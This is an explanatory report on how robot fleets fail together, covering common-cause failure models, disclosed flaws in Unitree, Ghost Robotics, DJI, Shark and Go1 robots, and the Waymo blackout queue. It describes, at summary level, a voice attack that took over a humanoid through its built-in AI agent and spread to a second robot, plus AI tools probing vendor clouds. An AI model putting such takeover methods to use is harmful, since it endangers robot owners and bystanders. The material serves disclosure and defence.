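Robots can also stop together without an intruder. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), a study of control systems in nuclear power plants, divides a common-cause failure into a cause and a coupling factor. The cause makes one component fail, and the coupling factor lets the same cause affect the others. If a security certificate expires and every robot in a fleet fails to start, the expiry is the cause and the robots' shared dependence on that certificate is the coupling factor.

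Suppose each of 100 robots fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 100 fail on a given day is 1/1,000 raised to the 100th power, or 10^-300, so in practice it would never happen. If all the robots depend on one cloud service that fails on one day in 1,000, the chance is 10^-3, and the whole fleet stops about once every three years.

Two fleets can each lose an average of a tenth of a robot per day but fail in different ways. In one, a single robot breaks down about every ten days, and another can cover its work. The other runs for years without a failure, and then every robot stops at once. A hospital that asks only for the average reliability of its delivery robots will not learn which kind of fleet it is buying.

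Most real systems lie between these extremes. Engineers often describe them with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from events affecting the whole group. It is typically 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment (Lagos and Ávila, 2026, *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*) and higher when components share their design, environment or maintenance. Robots in a fleet often share all three. With a beta factor of 5%, the 100 robots would all fail together on one day in 20,000, or about once in 55 years. With 50%, they would do so once in five or six years. Even with a beta factor of 1%, a total failure is far more likely than the 10^-300 calculated for independent robots, so that calculation is almost useless for predicting how a real fleet will fail.

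The beta factor for a particular fleet is hard to estimate. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) points out that engineers usually know a component's total failure rate well but have very little information about common-cause failures. For example, a robot maker may have records of thousands of individual breakdowns but none of a whole fleet stopping at once.

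Knowing how often pairs of robots fail together would not be enough to predict larger failures either. Lagos and Ávila compared several models in which any two components were equally likely to fail together. For systems of 30 components with a beta factor of 20%, the average number lost in the first failure ranged from 1.24 to 6, depending on the model. The lowest average came from a model in which components usually fail one at a time but a rare shock stops them all, as a failed cloud service would. The highest came from a model in which each shock hits every component with a fixed probability, as when heavy rain blinds some robots' cameras and spares others. The model with the highest average almost never produces a total failure, so the average number lost is a poor guide to the worst case.

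### Separate systems with the same weakness

Experiments show that using different software in each group makes failures only partly independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities wrote programs to the same specification without communicating. Their programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than chance would predict. Programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way.

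AI-written software has the same problem. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. They again found substantial shared failure. The paper also cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

Backups are even less reliable when they share one AI model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns of this problem in software agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that even separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways. Neither source measures how often this happens in robots.

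Machines that share no software can still fail together because of their surroundings. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a slippery road that impairs both a car's steering and the brakes meant to serve as the fallback. Icy roads would similarly affect every robotaxi in a city, regardless of manufacturer. Using different kinds of sensors can reduce such shared weaknesses but cannot eliminate them.

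The number of groups in N/m depends on the danger being modeled. A fleet with ten keys and one driving model counts as ten groups if the danger is a stolen key, but as one group if the danger is a mistake by the driving model.

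## Security tests on commercial walking robots

The calculations above assume that one robot can compromise another, or that one key opens many robots. Security researchers have tested both assumptions on walking robots sold to the public. Most chose models from the Chinese maker Unitree because these are available and affordable, as Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025).

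### A flaw in the wireless setup

The owner of a new Unitree robot uses Bluetooth to connect it to Wi-Fi. On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a flaw in this setup that gave anyone within Bluetooth range complete control of the robot. Every robot contained the same encryption keys, and the setup program did not check the text it received, so an intruder could hide commands in that text. Both are well-known types of weakness. The flaw affected the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoids G1 and H1. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) also lists a third humanoid, the R1.

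Makris and Finisterre's published demonstration only restarts a robot. They warned that an intruder could also install hidden software that blocks later updates, which would prevent the maker from repairing the robot remotely. They also called the flaw wormable, because an attack could spread between robots over Bluetooth. IEEE Spectrum describes this spread as an inference from how the flaw works and reports no test on a group of robots.

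Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. The flaw received an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, and the research group AHA! published the details on 26 September in *CVE-2025-35027* (2025). Three days later Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon, but did not name the repaired versions. Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to keep their robots on a separate Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. Police in Nottinghamshire, in the United Kingdom, had begun testing a Go2, and Makris said the force ignored the researchers' attempts to warn it.

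### What the G1 stores and sends

Alias Robotics published a broader study of the G1 the same month, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*. Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took the robot apart, examined its software and recorded its network traffic. One layer of the encryption that protects its settings used a fixed key. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre confirmed that several G1 robots shared this key, so anyone who extracts it from one can remove that layer on the others. They had not fully broken a second layer. Reading a robot's settings may help an intruder find a way in, but does not by itself let them command the robot.

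The G1 also sent reports to outside servers every five minutes without its user's permission. Mayoral-Vilches writes that the data included sound and images, but in the shorter paper with Makris and Finisterre, the researchers could not confirm that either left the robot. In their ten-minute recording, the reports covered the battery, the joints and the state of the software. Each report was about 4.5 kilobytes, far too small for video. But the main connection carried about one megabit per second, much more than these reports would need, so it is unclear what else the robot was sending.

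The connection matters more for coordinated harm than the reports do, because the same servers also help manage over-the-air updates, which makes them a shared control channel. The researchers ran an AI security tool on a G1 to find out whether a compromised robot could help someone attack Unitree's cloud. The tool mapped the services and prepared to log in, but the researchers stopped there for ethical reasons, so the experiment did not show whether one G1 could provide a route to all the others.

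The researchers told Unitree about their findings before publishing them. They considered the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, so cheaper or older models may well be less secure. Alias Robotics, which develops security software for robots, has a commercial interest in such findings.

### Takeovers in Shanghai

Researchers from Darknavy, a security firm based in Singapore and Shanghai, showed in late 2025 that one hacked robot could be used to hack another. At GEEKCon, a hacking event in Shanghai, they took full control of a Unitree humanoid by speaking to it, exploiting a flaw in its built-in AI agent. According to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025), that robot then compromised a second one, which had no internet connection, in under three minutes.

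The distance between the robots is uncertain. Fanatical Futurist reports that the wireless link was NFC, the technology used in contactless payment cards, which works over a few centimetres. However, the researchers' own description of their work on Unitree robots mentions Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and a radio system called LoRa, but not NFC. If the link was NFC, robots would have to almost touch for the compromise to spread, so it would have far fewer opportunities to spread through a fleet than with Bluetooth.

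Darknavy also demonstrated an attack on a Unitree humanoid to a reporter (Qiao, 2025, *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*). About a minute after the attack began, the robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed towards the reporter, swinging its fist. This is direct evidence that an intruder can cause dangerous movement as well as steal data. The team had also taken control of a four-legged robot from another Chinese maker, Deep Robotics, in an hour.

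In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a December 2025 talk, Qu, Xu and Xiao reported a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service through which they could take over any G1 connected to the internet. This describes what the flaw allowed, not how many robots they took over.

Qiao reports that Unitree set up a security department in the second half of 2025, while Deep Robotics and another maker, EngineAI, had not. Qiao does not report a fix for the flaws that Darknavy used. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer, told Qiao that makers often leave remote login and low-level motor control switched on because researchers and developers need them. Carmakers usually turn such functions off before selling a car.

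### A second Bluetooth flaw in the G1

In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two new ways to take over the G1 EDU, the research and education version of the G1 humanoid. Both gave full control of the computer that runs the motors, camera and speaker. Laflamme spent about three months on the work (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*). Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots.

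One method required access to the robot's network and exploited a chatbot program that did not check where it saved files. The other began over Bluetooth and exploited two flaws. Unitree's cloud service would give a robot's secret key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking that they owned the robot, and the robot's software had an error in how it handled memory. In *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*, the security firm VulnCheck rates the Bluetooth method 7.7 out of 10 for severity and classes it as a complex attack.

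Laflamme also made one compromised G1 attack another automatically, but tested this on only two robots in one room. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) found no confirmation that the flaws affect robots other than the G1 EDU, which Unitree sells as a separate model from the G1. Paganini's claim that the attack works on any G1 within Bluetooth range therefore goes beyond the evidence.

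Unitree responded much better than it had a year earlier. It added the missing ownership check in July 2026, about two months after Laflamme reported the problem, and paid at least $5,000 in rewards. The check blocked the demonstrated method of spread, but it did not cancel keys already obtained, so an intruder who had saved one could still use it. Fixing the flaws inside the robot required new software on each machine. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, and it reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

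Laflamme warned that an intruder with full control could turn off collision detection and other safety checks on a robot weighing about 40 kilograms. If so, those checks do not work as an independent safety controller.

### How one flaw reaches many robots

UniPwn exploited secret keys that were shared between robots. Someone who buys one robot can study it for as long as they like, and any key they find in it will work on every other robot that shares it. To make the robots safe again, the key has to be replaced on all of them. Makris had posted the keys online in July 2025, so by the time of the disclosure nobody needed a robot to get them.

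Each G1 EDU robot had its own key, but Unitree's cloud service would give any robot's key to anyone with an account, without checking whether they owned the robot. This removed the benefit of giving each robot in a fleet its own key.

Distance can still limit the damage. Laflamme had to be near a robot to start the Bluetooth attack, so someone in Shanghai could not take over a robot in London, even if it had the same flaw. The cloud flaw that Qu, Xu and Xiao reported did not require the attacker to be nearby.

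A central service also makes some repairs faster. Unitree corrected the ownership check on its own servers, which immediately protected every G1 EDU, including robots whose owners never install updates. Replacing a key built into thousands of robots takes much longer because each robot has to receive the new software.

### An emergency stop without a login

Robots from makers other than Unitree have security problems too. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, has published two advisories on the Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that armed forces and security teams use. The first, *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), described one critical flaw and two of high severity. The robot did not verify that commands came from its real control tablet, so a stranger could imitate the tablet and take full control of the robot through Wi-Fi or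 a mobile phone network. The controller app also contained the robot's Wi-Fi and login credentials. If Ghost Robotics supplied all its customers with the same app, those credentials might give access to more than one robot.

The second advisory, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (July 2026), covers three more high-severity flaws in a later version of the app. One let anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi open its control page without a login, then watch its cameras, steer it, change its sensors and operate the emergency stop. Another let someone with a modified app join a session unnoticed while the operator was using the robot. The third let someone on the local network disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control.

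A stranger who can press the emergency stop can interrupt the robot's work or leave it blocking a doorway. The loss of the operator's connection is probably more dangerous, because an operator who relies on the app to stop the robot could not do so while a stranger was steering it. INCIBE does not say that an intruder can disable the emergency stop itself.

When INCIBE published each advisory, it reported no available solution and listed no known attacks using the flaws. An intruder needs access to a local network to exploit the July flaws, and so can reach only nearby robots. INCIBE does not describe an attack spreading from one Vision 60 to another.

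### Counting the known flaws

Individual tests cannot show how common such flaws are. On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a public database covering robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the database's first figures, which include data up to 16 November. Of the 1,134 records the group assessed, 897 described flaws that someone could exploit over a network or from nearby, and only 8 described flaws that required touching the hardware.

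The database has 255 records specifically about robots:

| Property of the flaw | Records | Share of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Open to attack over a network, without a login or any action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
| Confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
| Possible serious effects on physical safety, in the group's judgement | 81 | 31.8% |

The most worrying flaws would be dangerous, unrepaired and open to attack over a network. Based on these totals, there could be anywhere from zero to 81 such flaws, depending on how much the categories overlap. Makers may also have quietly repaired some flaws whose records show no confirmed fix.

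The database counts flaws that people have found and published, so a robot appears once for each known flaw, and untested robots do not appear at all. Its figures therefore don't show that two thirds of robots are open to strangers. Suppose two models each have 20 flaws. If researchers can buy the first for the price of a small car and find 15 of its flaws, while the second is only available to a few factories, the first will look much less secure in the database. Unitree's prominence in the published tests may partly reflect how easily researchers can buy its robots.

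Older tests support that explanation. The security company IOActive (2026) reports that in 2017 its researchers found nearly 50 flaws in over a dozen robots from makers including SoftBank, Universal Robots and UBTECH. Researchers may also prefer to look for remote attacks, since these attract more attention than attacks that require physical access to the robot. The database may also have a commercial bias, because the security firm VicOne helped to build it. CTFtime's *robotichackingcommunity* lists VicOne's researchers as organizers of the community's events.

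The figures are more useful for comparing how often flaws are fixed. About 90% of the records on AI software had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with half of those on robots. Differences in how makers announce fixes could explain part of the gap, but the Vision 60 advisories show that some serious flaws have no announced fix.

### AI tools that look for flaws

Finding these flaws used to require specialist knowledge of radio links, robot software and electronics, but AI tools can now do much of this work. In *Cybersecurity AI* (March 2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues gave an AI security tool only the names of three products: a robot lawnmower, a window-cleaning robot and a powered exoskeleton (a wearable frame that helps people walk). A human operator supervised the tool and stepped in for safety when a test reached a maker's cloud.

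The study reports 38 flaws, 30 of which the team rated critical or high in severity. The tests took about 7 hours, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts. The most important finding for fleets was that the researchers could send commands to any of 267 connected lawnmowers. Every mower contained the same login for the maker's messaging server, and weak protection on that server revealed the connected mowers. The researchers do not report setting the whole fleet in motion.

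The experiment supports the claim that AI makes experts faster, but not the broader conclusion by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues that anyone with access to advanced AI tools can now hack such robots. Professionals guided the tool, the times were approximate, and there was no group of beginners for comparison. The team found two of the exoskeleton flaws by reading code and did not confirm them with a working attack. An independent human team also tested the exoskeleton and got similar results in about 5 hours, so at least one of the products was not very hard for experts to hack.

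None of the three products was a walking robot, and the G1 EDU seems to have been harder. Laflamme, also an author of the March study, needed about three months for it. AI tools may soon make that comparison out of date. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in December 2026 Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known historical bugs without hints when given a program's code. They also found new flaws in macOS and in an open-source design for security chips. Robot makers often keep their code secret, which slows outsiders, but they could run the same tools on it before selling a robot.

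Faster discovery only improves safety if makers act on the reports. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to contact all three makers, and Hypershell, which makes the exoskeleton, replied that it was not accepting reports from outside researchers. The team did not request entries in the CVE catalogue for the 38 flaws they found, because they thought the catalogue did little to get products repaired. Databases that rely on CVE may therefore miss these flaws.

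### From two robots to a fleet

The tests differ greatly in how close an intruder had to be and how many robots they involved.

| Test | Access needed | Largest number of robots shown |
|---|---|---|
| UniPwn | Bluetooth range | One at a time, with spread between robots as a prediction |
| Darknavy at GEEKCon | Speaking to the first robot | Two, the second compromised by the first |
| Laflamme's Bluetooth method | Bluetooth range and any Unitree account | Two in the test of spread |
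| Vision 60, July 2026 | The robot's internal Wi-Fi or local network | One at a time |
| Lawnmower study | Internet | 267 within reach of commands |

A test with two robots can show that a compromise passes from one to another, but demonstrating a chain would require the second robot to compromise a third. A two-robot test also cannot establish how fast a compromise would spread through a warehouse, where walls, distance and different software versions would prevent some attempts. Even if Laflamme's attack worked the first time, one success would be statistically compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. The reproduction number for a real fleet is therefore unknown.

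The lack of larger tests is weak evidence that larger attacks are impossible. Twenty G1 humanoids would cost about $400,000 at the $20,000 each that Paganini gives, and researchers cannot responsibly experiment on strangers' robots. Identical robots running the same software should also respond similarly to the same command, so someone who had already compromised twenty in one building could probably make them all walk forward or fall over at about the same time.

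Getting compromised robots to carry a heavy object together would be much harder, as the experiments on joint carrying showed. The published tests show that intruders can control individual walking robots and that a compromise can spread at short range. None describes even two compromised robots performing a physical task together.

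## Household robots exposed through their makers' cloud services

Flaws in makers' cloud services have exposed far more robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, than the tests on walking robots did. Early in 2026 Sammy Azdoufal wanted to use a PlayStation controller to steer his new Romo, a vacuum cleaner made by the Chinese drone company DJI. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum's app communicated with DJI's servers, then wrote a replacement app. The app connected using his own vacuum's token, a digital key that should give an owner access to only one device. The servers instead treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*.

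Experts guided the AI tool in the lawnmower study, so the study left open whether beginners could use such tools to find similar flaws. Azdoufal is not a security professional, and his case suggests that they sometimes can, at least when the server is as poorly protected as this one was.

### An incomplete repair

DJI says it found the flaw itself in late January, during a routine review. Two outside researchers then reported the same flaw, according to DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement*. Azdoufal doubts that the company knew about it first.

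*The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, a Verge article reposted by Digitpatrox, gives the most detailed account. DJI issued a first repair on 8 February but did not apply it to all its servers. On 10 February the company told The Verge that it had resolved the issue. About half an hour later, Azdoufal showed a reporter thousands of vacuums still sending him data. DJI completed a second repair that day, and by the next morning his app could not find any robots, including his own.

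Azdoufal said other flaws remained. One let owners watch their own vacuum's video without entering its security PIN, and The Verge withheld the details of another because it was so serious. DroneXL (2026) reported on 17 February that at least one flaw was still open and that DJI expected to fix it within weeks.

### What the reporter saw

In nine minutes, Azdoufal's laptop listed about 6,700 vacuums and collected more than 100,000 messages from DJI devices. The vacuums' messages included their serial numbers, the rooms they were cleaning and the obstacles they met. The reporter gave him the serial number of a vacuum that a colleague was reviewing in another country. Using it, Azdoufal correctly said the vacuum was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and he obtained an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home. He also opened the camera on his own vacuum without the PIN.

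There is less evidence that Azdoufal could drive other people's vacuums. He said he could steer them and watch and listen through them, and that he had tested this with a friend. DJI had blocked these functions before the demonstration, so the reporter did not see them work on the colleague's vacuum. DJI accepts that strangers could in theory have watched live video, but did not mention steering in its statement. DroneXL's prediction that Congress would see footage of Azdoufal driving strangers' vacuums goes beyond what the reporter saw.

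Reading a robot's messages and sending it commands are separate permissions, so a server may allow one and refuse the other. The demonstration is strong evidence that one person could monitor thousands of homes, but nobody showed one person making thousands of Romos move.

### Shark vacuums that could command each other

A second case, involving Shark vacuums from the American company SharkNinja, provides better evidence of control. Each vacuum used a digital certificate to prove its identity to Amazon's cloud service. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 found that SharkNinja had not restricted each certificate to its own vacuum. Anyone who extracted one could send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same geographical region of Amazon's cloud.

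Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* notes that the first step required physical access to a vacuum. This makes a casual attack less likely, but a determined intruder could buy a vacuum, take it apart at home, and carry out the remaining steps remotely.

Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the researcher tested the method on two vacuums he had bought, using the certificate from one to take control of the other. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, the method worked across different models and let him watch live video from the second vacuum's camera. The security news site CyberInsider reports that he also controlled a vacuum's movement.

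He could run almost any command on the second vacuum's computer, including ones the owner's app did not offer. An intruder with that much control might install software that stays on the robot after the maker repairs its servers. There is no public evidence that anyone did this to a customer's vacuum.

SharkNinja took much longer than DJI to fix its flaw. The researcher reported it on 1 March, and the company acknowledged the report on 12 March. On 3 July it promised to provide a completion date by 10 July, but it didn't. He published his findings on 13 July, and SharkNinja repaired the flaw a week later, more than four months after his first report. As with Unitree's ownership check, the repair required only a change to the company's cloud settings, but owners had to wait for the company to make it.

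### What 674,000 replies mean

To estimate how many robots the flaw affected, tokay0 monitored one Amazon region for 24 hours. He saw serial numbers for 1,517,605 devices, and 673,816 of them (44%) sent a reply associated with the command feature.

Each reply showed that a device was online and probably had the software that handled such commands. The researcher did not take over these devices and reported controlling only his own vacuums, so nobody knows how many of the others would have carried out a harmful instruction. Some may have had no camera, and others may have run software that restricted what a command could do. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) correctly describes them as devices that the researcher observed but did not test individually. IoT For All, a trade newsletter, overstated the finding when it wrote that the replies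 "confirmed" that the devices were exploitable.

The total could also be too low, because it left out other regions and any vacuum that was switched off that day. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* quotes the researcher as saying that it was difficult to estimate how many devices the flaw affected, and even harder to tell which ones carried certificates with excessive permissions.

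The number of vacuums with faulty certificates affects how easily an intruder can find such a vacuum, but the possible damage depends on how many vacuums would accept commands sent with one of those certificates. If only 100 vacuums had faulty certificates but 500,000 would accept such commands, an intruder who bought one of the 100 could command all of the 500,000 that were in the same region. Because the attack worked between different models, a very large number of Shark vacuums were probably vulnerable, though the replies do not include an exact figure.

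### A hidden connection in robot dogs

In an earlier case, Unitree's Go1, a four-legged consumer robot, came with an undocumented remote-access service. The service started whenever the robot did and connected it to the internet, even through a firewall. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), Unitree or anyone else with a valid key could use the service to take complete control of a robot. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who later disclosed the UniPwn Bluetooth flaw, found the service and confirmed that it worked by testing it on each other's robots.

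They had raised their suspicions with Unitree in December 2023 and published their findings on 21 March 2025. Unitree cancelled the management key two days later. It told Axios that hackers had obtained the key illegally, that it had shut the service down and that its newer robots were unaffected. *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (Axios, 2025) reports that Makris could not tell whether Unitree had meant to create a way to spy on customers or had simply designed the system badly. AHA! advised owners to remove the service from their robots, because a new key would expose them again.

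CyberInsider reports that the two researchers identified 1,919 Go1 robots that had connected to the service, including some at universities in North America. AHA! does not say how many robots were within reach. The 1,919 figure covers every robot seen on the service, so the number online at any one moment was probably smaller. Some owners may also have been better protected, since Axios reports that full control depended on the robot still having its factory password.

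### Proving identity and having permission

The three cases have a similar flaw in authorization. Authentication checks that a user or device is genuine, and authorization checks that it is allowed to do what it requests. A hotel receptionist who checks a guest's passport and then hands over a card that opens every room has authenticated the guest but failed to limit the guest's access to the right room.

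DJI's vacuums exchanged messages with the app through a broker, a server that receives messages and passes them on. A well-designed broker keeps a list of the messages each user may read and send. DJI's broker accepted Azdoufal's token because it was valid, but did not check which vacuums belonged to him. The Shark certificate was also valid, and without a similar check, it could be used to send commands to other people's vacuums as well as read their data. Edwin Shuttleworth, a security tester at Finite State, called the Shark case a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure" in a comment quoted in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026).

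The Go1 fits this description less well. A management key is supposed to give access to many robots, so the service may have worked as its designers intended. The danger arose because one key gave so much access, someone outside the company obtained it, and owners did not know the service existed.

| Case | What the system accepted | Robots observed | Control tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo | Any genuine user's token | About 6,700 in nine minutes | Azdoufal's own vacuum, plus a test with a friend by his account |
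| Shark | A certificate from a genuine vacuum | 673,816 replies in 24 hours | The researcher's own vacuums |
| Unitree Go1 | A valid management key | 1,919 that had connected at some time | The two researchers' robots |

Encryption does not solve this problem. DJI emphasized that the Romo's messages were always encrypted on their way to the server. DroneXL accepts this but calls it beside the point, because encryption only keeps outsiders from reading messages in transit. Azdoufal had logged in as a genuine user, and the server gave him the messages in readable form.

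Giving every robot its own key does not solve the problem either, unless each key works for only one robot. The Shark vacuums had individual certificates, but a certificate with excessive permissions worked throughout its region. The earlier formula puts the loss from one stolen key at N/m, where m is the number of groups. Here m was only the number of Amazon regions, one of which contained about 1.5 million devices. Issuing more certificates could even make the fleet less safe, because an intruder needed only one with excessive permissions.

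This kind of mistake is familiar and not especially hard to find. In *Hacking a Robot Vacuum*, Schneier (2026) responded to the Romo case by saying that everyone already knew connected devices were insecure. IoT For All reports that Amazon's auditing tool warns customers about excessive permissions like those on the Shark certificate. Formal approval may not catch the problem, since DJI's post about the flaw lists three security certifications that the Romo already held.

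### Why no coordinated harm followed

None of the three cases led to any known coordinated harm, partly because the people who found the flaws wanted them fixed. Azdoufal had been playing with his own vacuum, and the other researchers tested control only on robots they owned.

It is harder to be sure that nobody else used the flaws. DJI told The Verge that almost all the suspicious activity came from researchers, with "only a handful of potential exceptions", and later posted that it had found no evidence of anyone misusing customers' data. Both statements rely on the company's own records. For Shark, the lack of public evidence is weaker reassurance, because owners would probably not notice a stranger copying a map of their home.

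Some intruders will misuse household robots for amusement. Digitpatrox reports that in 2024 hackers took over vacuums made by the Chinese company Ecovacs, chased pets with them and shouted racist insults through their speakers. It is unclear from the brief account whether several vacuums acted on one command.

A robot vacuum also can't do much physical damage, and its camera and maps would be more useful to an intruder than control of its movement. The vacuums are in separate homes, so even someone who commanded all 6,700 Romos could not gather them in one place for a joint physical task.

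### What applies to stronger robots

This kind of server error can affect humanoids as well as vacuums, because a message broker can pass commands to either. The missing ownership check for Unitree's G1 EDU was the same kind of error. It did not by itself allow control from a distance, because Laflamme's attack also required the attacker to be within Bluetooth range.

The Shark figures do not apply to humanoid robots, at least for now. About 38,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, less than 6% of the number of Shark devices that replied in one day, and they come from several makers with separate servers.

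An attacker may have less control over a humanoid than over a vacuum if the humanoid has an independent safety controller. But humanoids working together at one site would lack the protection that vacuums get from being in separate homes.

Yard robots fall between the two. In May 2026, the manufacturer Yarbo announced repairs to its remote diagnostic system after Makris reported flaws in it. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training, describes a video from The Verge in which journalists back away as a remotely controlled Yarbo mower lurches forward. This second-hand description covers a single machine, so it doesn't show how many mowers one person could have moved. But an intruder would not need much skill or coordination to hurt someone with a mower's blades.

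## Robotaxi fleets that stopped or clustered without an attacker

Robotaxi fleets have caused coordinated harm by accident, though no intruder is known to have used a fleet of household robots to cause it. In San Francisco and Wuhan, many cars stopped in traffic on one evening in each city because of something they shared. In Atlanta, empty cars kept driving into the same dead-end street.

### The San Francisco blackout

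On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits at the junction for an answer.

For hours this worked well. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi passenger services, that the trouble began at about 5 p.m. Requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to their depots. It resumed service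 the next day, except where the power was still off.

According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help, or almost two per car. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to collect it after the rest. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mistook stops for cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

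### How the requests formed a queue

As an illustration, suppose 20 remote workers serve 400 cars and spend 30 seconds on each request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day each car drives for an hour between requests, so about seven requests arrive each minute and a worker answers each one immediately.

In a blackout, each car might meet a junction it is unsure about after every 8 minutes of driving. If no car had to wait, the fleet of 400 would send 50 requests a minute, but the workers can answer only 40. The queue grows until 80 cars are stopped and the 320 still moving send 40 requests a minute. Each stop then lasts 2 minutes, because 80 cars are sharing 40 answers a minute.

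| Cars | Driving time between requests | Cars stopped at any moment | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 60 minutes | About 3 | 30 seconds |
| 400 | 8 minutes | 80 | 2 minutes |
| 800 | 8 minutes | 480 | 12 minutes |
| 800 | 24 minutes | About 16 | 30 seconds |

Doubling the fleet without hiring more workers increases the number of stopped cars sixfold, because the workers can still keep only 320 moving. A fleet of 100 cars would have no queue in the same blackout, which may be why Waymo did not notice the weakness earlier. It introduced the confirmation checks when its service was small, and says they worked in smaller outages.

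The ratio of remote assistants to cars is uncertain, and Waymo refused to disclose it at the hearing. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) puts the number of assistants at about 70, divided between the United States and the Philippines. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the blackout, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. If both figures are right, there was about one assistant for every 36 cars, and each assistant on duty covered more cars than that if the 70 worked in shifts.

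### Ambulances, fire engines and a second queue

San Francisco's transport agency gave the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the fire, police and emergency management departments. It found 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m., and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car fully blocked a street that firefighters had to use to reach a fire.

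City staff who wanted a car moved had to call a Waymo hotline, which was overloaded too. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One caller was on hold for most of a 53-minute call. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The same surge therefore disrupted both the help that should have kept the cars moving and the backup for when they got stranded.

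Overload doesn't explain every case. Firefighters found a Waymo blocking traffic near the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., when the company says its cars were having no notable trouble with dark signals. Reports also peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. The suspension ended new trips but did not remove cars that were already stuck.

The total harm is hard to measure. A Waymo representative told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The fire department's records list three incidents, which is consistent with that statement, but the city says its staff were too busy to record everything. The city also accepts that the cars' effects are difficult to separate from the blackout's. The ambulance delay is the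 clearest evidence of harm, because the city recorded both the obstacle and the time lost.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo now receives an internal alert when requests about dead traffic lights spike, so that it can respond sooner. It can also mark part of a city as blacked out. This gives cars there the reason the signals are dark, so they send fewer requests for help. In the example above, a fleet of 800 cars that sent a third as many requests would have almost no queue with the same 20 workers.

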